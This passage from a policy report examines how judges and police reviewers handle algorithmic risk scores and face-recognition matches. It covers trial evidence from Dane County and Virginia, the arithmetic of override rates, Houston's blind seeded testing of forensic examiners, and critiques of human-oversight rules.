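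Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to help judges identify low-risk people who could be kept out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence weakened over time. A trial that lasts a year or two might therefore overstate the effect a tool will have once judges are used to it.

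Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The judges' review therefore cancelled part of the reduction in imprisonment that the legislature wanted. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had correctly identified and imprisoned the more dangerous people, the increase in reoffending would have been larger than Stevenson and Doleac estimated.

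A defendant's age, marital status and employment were all linked to milder sentences than the tool's advice implied, while Black defendants tended to receive longer ones. A judge could defend giving weight to a job or a marriage, since either might help someone stay out of trouble. Judges have no such defence for giving weight to race, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that they may have been biased. Details that the researchers couldn't see might explain some of the gap, but a court with this pattern should examine its overrides closely.

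### What 22 earlier studies found

Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies in a 2019 meta-analysis, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. Risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). If 50 out of 100 people would have been incarcerated without a tool, the first ratio implies about 39 with one. If 30 out of 100 would have reoffended without a tool, the second implies about 27 with one.

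Those would be worthwhile gains, and larger than any in the Dane County trial. But Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. A state that adopts a risk tool often changes other policies at the same time, as Kentucky did, so differences between the years before and after may be due to those other changes rather than the tool. The randomised trial deserves more weight on whether the score itself helps, although it covers only one county.

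Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2024 review of 21 articles by Lawson and colleagues, who found little evidence that risk tools widened racial or ethnic gaps. Lawson and colleagues too noted a shortage of good studies, so a court shouldn't take their finding as proof that its own tool is harmless.

### Why the effects are so small

Danser and colleagues think the PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores, and the pattern was similar for new crimes. Even a judge who paid close attention to such a score would learn little from it.

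Their other explanation is that bail itself made little difference, and even a perfect prediction can't prevent a crime if the judge has no effective way to respond to it. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently under, for example, a small cash bail than under a signature bond.

Some arithmetic helps reconcile the two kinds of result. In the 948 cases with the score, the 5.6-point increase in agreement amounts to about 53 decisions. If 5% of the people affected by those decisions responded to bail, the score would have changed the behaviour of about three. More than 250 people in the 948 cases were arrested again, so a difference of three would go unnoticed. Danser and colleagues call both explanations their best guess, but together the explanations can account for the lack of any effect on crime without assuming that judges ignored the score.

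Another common explanation is that judges' overrides cancel out the benefits of good advice. This fits Virginia better than Dane County. Following the advice in Virginia would have sent fewer people to prison, while judges in Dane County imposed less unnecessary cash bail than they would have by following the tool.

Sentencing judges can lawfully pursue aims other than reducing risk, which may also explain some of the disagreement in Virginia. Bail judges have less room to pursue such aims, so this explanation is weaker for the results in Dane County and Utah.

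An agency should find out which explanation applies before it tries to make judges follow a tool more often. If judges in Dane County had followed the tool more often, they would probably have set more cash bail, with little effect on crime. The county might have gained more by testing whether text reminders or help with transport get people to court. Virginia lawmakers who wanted fewer people in prison had a better reason to ask why judges rejected the advice.

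### Where the results may not apply

Nearly all of this research comes from the United States, where money bail is common and judges often decide within minutes. The results may not apply in countries where courts don't use money bail. The tools were also simple, so the trials can't show how judges would respond to a much more accurate system, or to one that writes persuasive arguments.

The Dane County results also reflect the habits of one county's commissioners. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from the trial to simulate judges who respond to the score in different ways, and examines how those differences change the effect a trial would measure. The same trial could produce a different result in a county whose judges distrust the tool.

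Both trials may also have underestimated the effect of the advice, because the same judges decided cases with and without the score. A judge who sees the score in half of all cases may learn which facts it counts and start to apply them in the other half. Decisions in the two groups would then be more alike. Imai and colleagues assume that this didn't happen and reduce the risk by using only each person's first arrest, but a judge could still learn from other people's cases.

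Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that arrest data exaggerate racial differences in risk. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents are more likely than people elsewhere to be arrested for the same behaviour. This should affect both groups in a randomised trial equally, so it does little to distort the comparison between judges with and without the score. It matters more when researchers compare judges against an algorithm designed to predict arrests, because a judge who allows for heavy policing may appear to make more mistakes.

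The researchers in Wisconsin and Utah randomised who received the score but not how judges reviewed it, so their results don't show whether judges would do better with training, more time or a rule requiring a provisional decision before they see the score. A court could test that rule by applying it in a random half of its cases.

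## Auditing the reviewers

A randomised trial can show whether review helped in one court, but an agency also needs to know whether its own reviewers are catching errors this year. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject, and the Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to publish it. The rate alone is weak evidence of how well reviewers are working, because a low rate may mean that the tool is accurate or that nobody is checking it, and a high rate may come from careful reviewers or erratic ones.

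### How an 8% override rate can hide extra errors

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, each a choice between two actions, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers override 80 recommendations, which corrects 30 errors and creates 50 new ones. The final decisions then contain 120 errors, the 70 that reviewers missed and the 50 they created, compared with 100 without review.

The table compares this team with two others that also override 80 recommendations.

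| Team | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The team above | 30 | 50 | 120 |
| A careful team | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| A team that overrides at random | 8 | 72 | 164 |

These teams differ in the share of wrong recommendations they catch and the share of right ones they wrongly override. The first team catches 30% of the wrong recommendations and overrides 5.6% of the right ones (50 of 900). It has some skill, since it is five times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. It still adds more errors than it removes because there are nine times as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

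This problem gets worse as tools improve. Of the 292 camera alerts in Western Australia, 283 were correct. An officer who caught 80% of the nine wrong alerts would still add errors overall if they dismissed more than about 2.5% of the correct ones. A force might accept that if it would rather miss a few wanted people than stop one stranger. It should therefore report the share of wrong alerts caught and the share of correct alerts dismissed, as well as total errors.

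A target for overrides would make matters worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) criticises guidance that treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. An agency could satisfy such guidance by telling staff to disagree more often, even if they mostly overrode correct outputs. Green argues that policymakers who distrust a tool enough to want many overrides should improve it or stop using it.

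### Splitting the results

An agency should calculate both measures for each reviewer, because a team that catches half of all wrong outputs may consist of one person who catches 80% and another who catches 20%. It should also break the results down by the affected person's demographic group. A reviewer could reject most false matches of white men but accept most false matches of Black women, and an average over mostly white faces would hide the difference.

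Audits should also separate results by direction, because a wrong "release" and a wrong "detain" in a bail case harm different people. In matching tasks, a single accuracy figure can hide differences between same-source and different-source comparisons. The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas, which is independent of the police, slips test cases into its firearms examiners' ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one in these tests between December 2015 and June 2021. But they answered "inconclusive" in 106 of 143 comparisons of items from different guns (74%), and in only 119 of 386 comparisons of items from the same gun (31%).

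The laboratory doesn't count a technically sound "inconclusive" as an error, and it had deliberately included some poor evidence. An innocent gun owner would still be much less likely than a guilty one to get a clear answer. An audit of face reviewers should count "inconclusive" answers separately for right and wrong candidates.

### Seeded cases in a crime laboratory

To calculate these shares, an agency has to know which outputs were wrong. The most direct way to find out is to use seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers placed unannounced in a reviewer's ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston centre has done this since 2015.

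A quality division, separate from the sections it tests, prepares each test case with an invented name, a case number from the police records system and realistic packaging. Several police officers let the division submit requests in their names, and it warns them each time so that they don't give the test away if an examiner calls. For fingerprint cases, the local database contains staff volunteers' prints under five false identities. The division uses only burglaries and other nonviolent crimes, because examiners don't search prints from those crimes in state or federal databases.

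By the end of 2018, examiners had completed 901 seeded cases, spotted 51 and made no errors that the centre counted as unsatisfactory. Some recognised tests because the handwriting on the form was too neat, and one because the prints on a crowbar didn't match the way people hold one. The centre gives a Starbucks gift card to anyone who spots a test and charges $1 for a wrong guess.

That record is less informative about individual reviewers than it seems. Only 107 of the cases were fingerprint comparisons, and a perfect score on 107 is compatible with an error rate of almost 3%. A test that everyone passes also can't show which reviewers are weaker. Seeded face searches should therefore include lookalikes convincing enough to fool some reviewers.

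The programme did find faults in procedures. In one case a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and the centre added a third check. In another, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The quality division had contaminated the sample, so an agency should check a test's expected answer before it blames a reviewer.

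Announced tests are easier to run but may overstate how well people perform. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) cites two studies from the 1970s in which drug laboratories missed more drugs when they didn't know they were being tested. Even so, only 10% of American forensic laboratories ran blind tests in 2014, while 98% ran some kind of proficiency test.

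### How many seeded cases an audit needs

Suppose a force wants its reviewers to catch 80% of wrong matches and would not accept 60%. It gives a reviewer a number of seeded wrong matches and asks whether the result is clearly different from 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of recognising a reviewer who really catches 80%. With the usual normal approximation, the number of cases is:

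n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 42

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. A reviewer would have to catch at least 32 of the 42 wrong matches to show they beat the 60% benchmark. Comparing two reviewers takes more wrong matches, about 82 each, because luck affects both scores.

These numbers cover only wrong outputs. The force also needs seeded cases in which the software is right, or reviewers could score well by rejecting everything. A reviewer who rejects none of 59 correct matches very probably wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of correct matches overall. To report results separately for two groups of people, the force would need 42 wrong matches for each group.

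Whether this is feasible depends on the workload. Houston aims to seed cases equal to 5% of each section's casework. At that rate, an office where each reviewer checks 60 candidate lists a day, like the Australian passport staff, could seed 42 wrong lists per person in 14 working days. Houston's fingerprint comparison section received about ten seeded cases a month in 2018. If ten examiners shared them equally, each would need three and a half years to reach 42. A small unit can use seeded cases to assess its team as a whole but would need longer announced tests to judge individuals.

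In a large unit, some reviewers will get low scores by chance. If 40 reviewers each catch 60% of wrong matches on average, about one will score low enough on a test to seem worse than that. The force should repeat the test before it takes anyone off the work.

### Where seeding is safe

Face searches are among the easier outputs to test with planted cases. Quality staff could photograph a volunteer who isn't on file and run the search, so that every candidate on the list is wrong. To create a case with a correct match, they could first add an older picture of the volunteer to the local database under a false name. But the wrong candidates are real people, so if a reviewer accepts one, someone who knows about the test must stop the report before a detective acts on it.

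Reviewers who talk directly to detectives are harder to test, since one phone call could reveal that a case is invented. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* treats as a precondition for blind testing the use of case managers, who stand between the people requesting tests and the analysts. A police force could use the same arrangement for face searches, which would also keep detectives from telling reviewers whom they suspect.

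For other outputs, planting errors in live work is too dangerous. A false gun alert could send armed officers to a school, so an agency should test the people who review gun alerts in drills where nobody can dispatch the police. It also should not plant a false sentence in the draft of a real police report, because an officer who missed it would sign a false statement about a real person. Officers can instead be tested on drafts generated from old or staged recordings.

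Testing reviewers with an invented defendant at a live bail hearing would require a false sworn statement and take time from someone waiting in jail. Changing a real defendant's score would be worse. Courts and probation services can instead use closed files with planted mistakes, though staff will know they are being tested. They can also learn from accidental errors. When an agency discovers that a fault has produced wrong scores, as Allegheny County did, it should keep the faulty data until it has worked out how many of those scores its staff caught.

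Seeding also costs money and can reduce reviewers' goodwill. Hundl and colleagues think a programme across several kinds of evidence needs at least two full-time staff. Reviewers can know that seeded cases exist without knowing which they are, so the tests need not be a trap. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, a survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, found that examiners viewed blind tests more favourably if their laboratories used them. Experience with the tests may have won them over, or laboratories with willing staff may have been more likely to adopt them.

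Managers may worry more that they could have to disclose the results in court. Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Evidence*, found that an examiner's blind test results can influence jurors, especially when a defence lawyer draws attention to them. That is a reason to disclose the results, because a defendant should be able to learn that the person who confirmed the match accepts four wrong matches in ten. Houston publishes its results online, but many managers from other laboratories told Mejia and colleagues that they might not be able to do the same.

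### Re-reviewing real cases and following outcomes

Seeded cases measure how reviewers handle the errors that testers think of. To learn about the errors that actually occur, an agency can give a sample of completed cases to a second reviewer for a blind review.

A simple random sample would waste much of the effort, because a sample of 100 from the example's 1,000 recommendations would contain only about eight overrides. The agency could instead re-review all 80 overrides and 100 of the 920 acceptances. If the second reviewers judged correctly, they would find the 50 correct recommendations that the first reviewers wrongly overrode, and about eight wrong acceptances. Multiplying those eight by 9.2 gives about 70 wrong acceptances among all 920.

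The second reviewer may be wrong, however. Mejia and colleagues point out that blind re-examination measures whether examiners agree, not whether they are accurate. Disagreement is still a useful warning. In eight of 40 blind re-examinations by Houston's firearms section, the two examiners at first reached different conclusions, though they later agreed each time. The section's final reports would not have shown how often its examiners differed.

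Later outcomes can settle some of these disagreements. Bank records may clear a suspect, or a recording may contradict a signed report. Bail decisions are harder to check because a court can't observe how the defendants it detained would have behaved if released (the selective labels problem), so it has to compare judges with the tool at equal release rates. Outcomes also arrive late. If an agency relies on wrongful arrests to identify a reviewer who is bad at comparing faces, it will find out only after innocent people have been jailed.

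### What should follow from a bad result

The right response depends on whether the problem lies with one reviewer, the working conditions or the tool.

| Audit result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer accepts many wrong outputs | Lack of skill or attention | Supervised practice, and no solo reviews until the person passes a new test |
| One reviewer rejects many right outputs | Reliance on irrelevant details | A second reviewer must agree before an override takes effect |
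| Most reviewers accept the same wrong outputs | Convincing lookalikes or too little time | A smaller caseload, a different display or a stricter cut-off |
| The team adds more errors than it removes | Reviewers know less than the tool | A trial of fewer overrides, with new information or training for reviewers |
| Too many wrong outputs get through even with good reviewers | A poor tool | Withdrawal of the tool |

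If an agency removes a reviewer's authority to override, it must give that authority to someone else. If that person remained the only reviewer, they would be signing off on outputs they could not overturn, and for high-risk systems this would conflict with the EU rules on oversight once those rules apply. Adding a second reviewer is a poor response when the whole team accepts the same lookalikes as matches.

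When a reviewer fails a test, the agency should also re-review every match that person has accepted since last passing one, starting with cases where the suspect is in custody, and tell the defence about any decision that changes.

Penalties should be restrained, because staff who fear them will look for ways to recognise the tests. Mejia and colleagues recommend following airlines, which treat a crash in a simulator as a chance to learn. That approach suits a first failure, but it would be harder to justify for a reviewer who still accepts most wrong matches after more training.

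An agency should decide in advance what would make it withdraw a tool, because it will be reluctant to withdraw one it has paid for. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026) calls for systems that pose a substantial risk to be reassessed every year, and immediately after evidence of systematic errors. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, by Recidiviz, a non-profit that makes software for prisons and probation services, describes a rule under which each tool must meet a standard before wider use and automatically returns to the previous phase after a sustained spike in errors. Recidiviz sets the standards for its own products, so an agency that uses them would want to write the error limits into the contract and count the errors itself.

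### Judges

A court can't treat judges like face examiners. American courts accepted risk scores because judges remained free to reject them, so an administrator who took that freedom away from judges with poor results would remove the safeguard those rulings depend on. Even publishing a ranking of judges could push them to follow the scores, particularly before an election, and the ranking would be unreliable because estimates for individual judges are so uncertain.

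Judicial independence protects a judge from pressure over a decision, but it still allows courts to study patterns across decisions. Defendants have a strong interest in knowing whether judges override a recommendation of release more often for Black people than for white people with similar records. The judiciary could run the audit itself, give each judge their own results in private and publish results for the court as a whole. It could then change conditions for every judge equally, such as the training, the information in the file or whether judges see the score. Appeals would remain the way to reverse a particular decision.

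### Green's case against relying on oversight

An audit assumes that review can work. Green thinks governments have had little reason to assume so. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms: 20 restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. His argument has three steps:

1. People are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London, where police judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate.
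2. Because a rule requiring oversight reassures the public, agencies can adopt tools that would otherwise look too inaccurate or unjust to use.
3. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to check it.

Detroit is Green's main example of the third step. After the false match that led to Robert Williams's arrest, the companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". According to Green, the same chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had done poor work, but the chief had chosen to give detectives the software.

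Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court approved of risk scores because they could improve sentencing, but upheld the sentence because the score hadn't changed it. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and the court's reassurance wouldn't apply to those.

He would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting a tool for important decisions, an agency would have to show in a written report that the tool is suitable and that people can oversee it. It would run experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the tool. An elected body or the public would have to approve the report, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring what reviewers did, including whether overrides differed by race.

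Green's claim that oversight usually fails is too broad. He acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline staff caught many of their tool's errors, and that asking people for a provisional decision before they see the output can help. Later evidence from Dane County also counts against the claim, because judges there imposed less unnecessary cash bail than their tool would have. The study by Angelova and colleagues supports him, since most of the judges did worse than the algorithm. These mixed results strengthen his case for testing oversight first, because an agency can't predict whether its reviewers will improve on the tool's decisions.

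Another reply is that Green's rule holds a new tool to a higher standard than the unaided judges or detectives it would assist, who never had to prove their accuracy. An agency might then reject a useful tool and continue making worse decisions. Green answers that an agency can reject a tool and still reform its service in other ways. That is true, but the agency should still test how well people decide without the tool, or it won't know whether the tool would improve their decisions.

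A reviewer and a police chief can also both be held responsible. Detroit's 2024 settlement placed duties on the whole department. But Green argues that even perfect oversight would make it easier to keep tools that expand surveillance or entrench inequality, and he favours banning police face recognition. Seeded cases can't settle whether the police should be running the searches, because they only measure how often reviewers are right.

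### Testing compliance with oversight rules

Regulators would need a way to check the proof Green demands. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to test compliance with the EU's AI Act. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An auditor running an empirical test would watch reviewers at work for a set period and count how many wrong outputs they noticed and correctly overrode.

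The checklist takes few resources, but a force could meet every item on it while its reviewers approved every match. A proper test needs people who know how to run experiments, and its results may not apply to another task or agency. Langer and colleagues also note that nobody has settled how often to repeat the test, or whether to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Some duties, such as checking for fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against, because fairness has several definitions and a system can't satisfy them all. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist and the test, perhaps by requiring a test when the checklist gives an unclear result.

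For police face searches, a checklist alone is too lenient, because it can show no problems even when the reviewers are poor. A better compromise would be to add the reviewers' test results to it. The auditor would ask how many seeded wrong matches the reviewers had received in the past year, how many they caught, how many correct matches they rejected, and what the force did about anyone who fell short. This would take little longer than asking about a training course.

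Mejia and colleagues propose that crime laboratories form a consortium to exchange test materials. Police forces that use the same face search software could do likewise to share the cost, though each would still have to run the cases through its own database and reviewers. NIST's *Findings and Recommendation Field Testing Law Enforcement AI Tools* offers police a checklist for testing an AI tool before they fully adopt it. A force that follows it could include its reviewers in the trial and find out whether they catch the tool's errors before one leads to an arrest.
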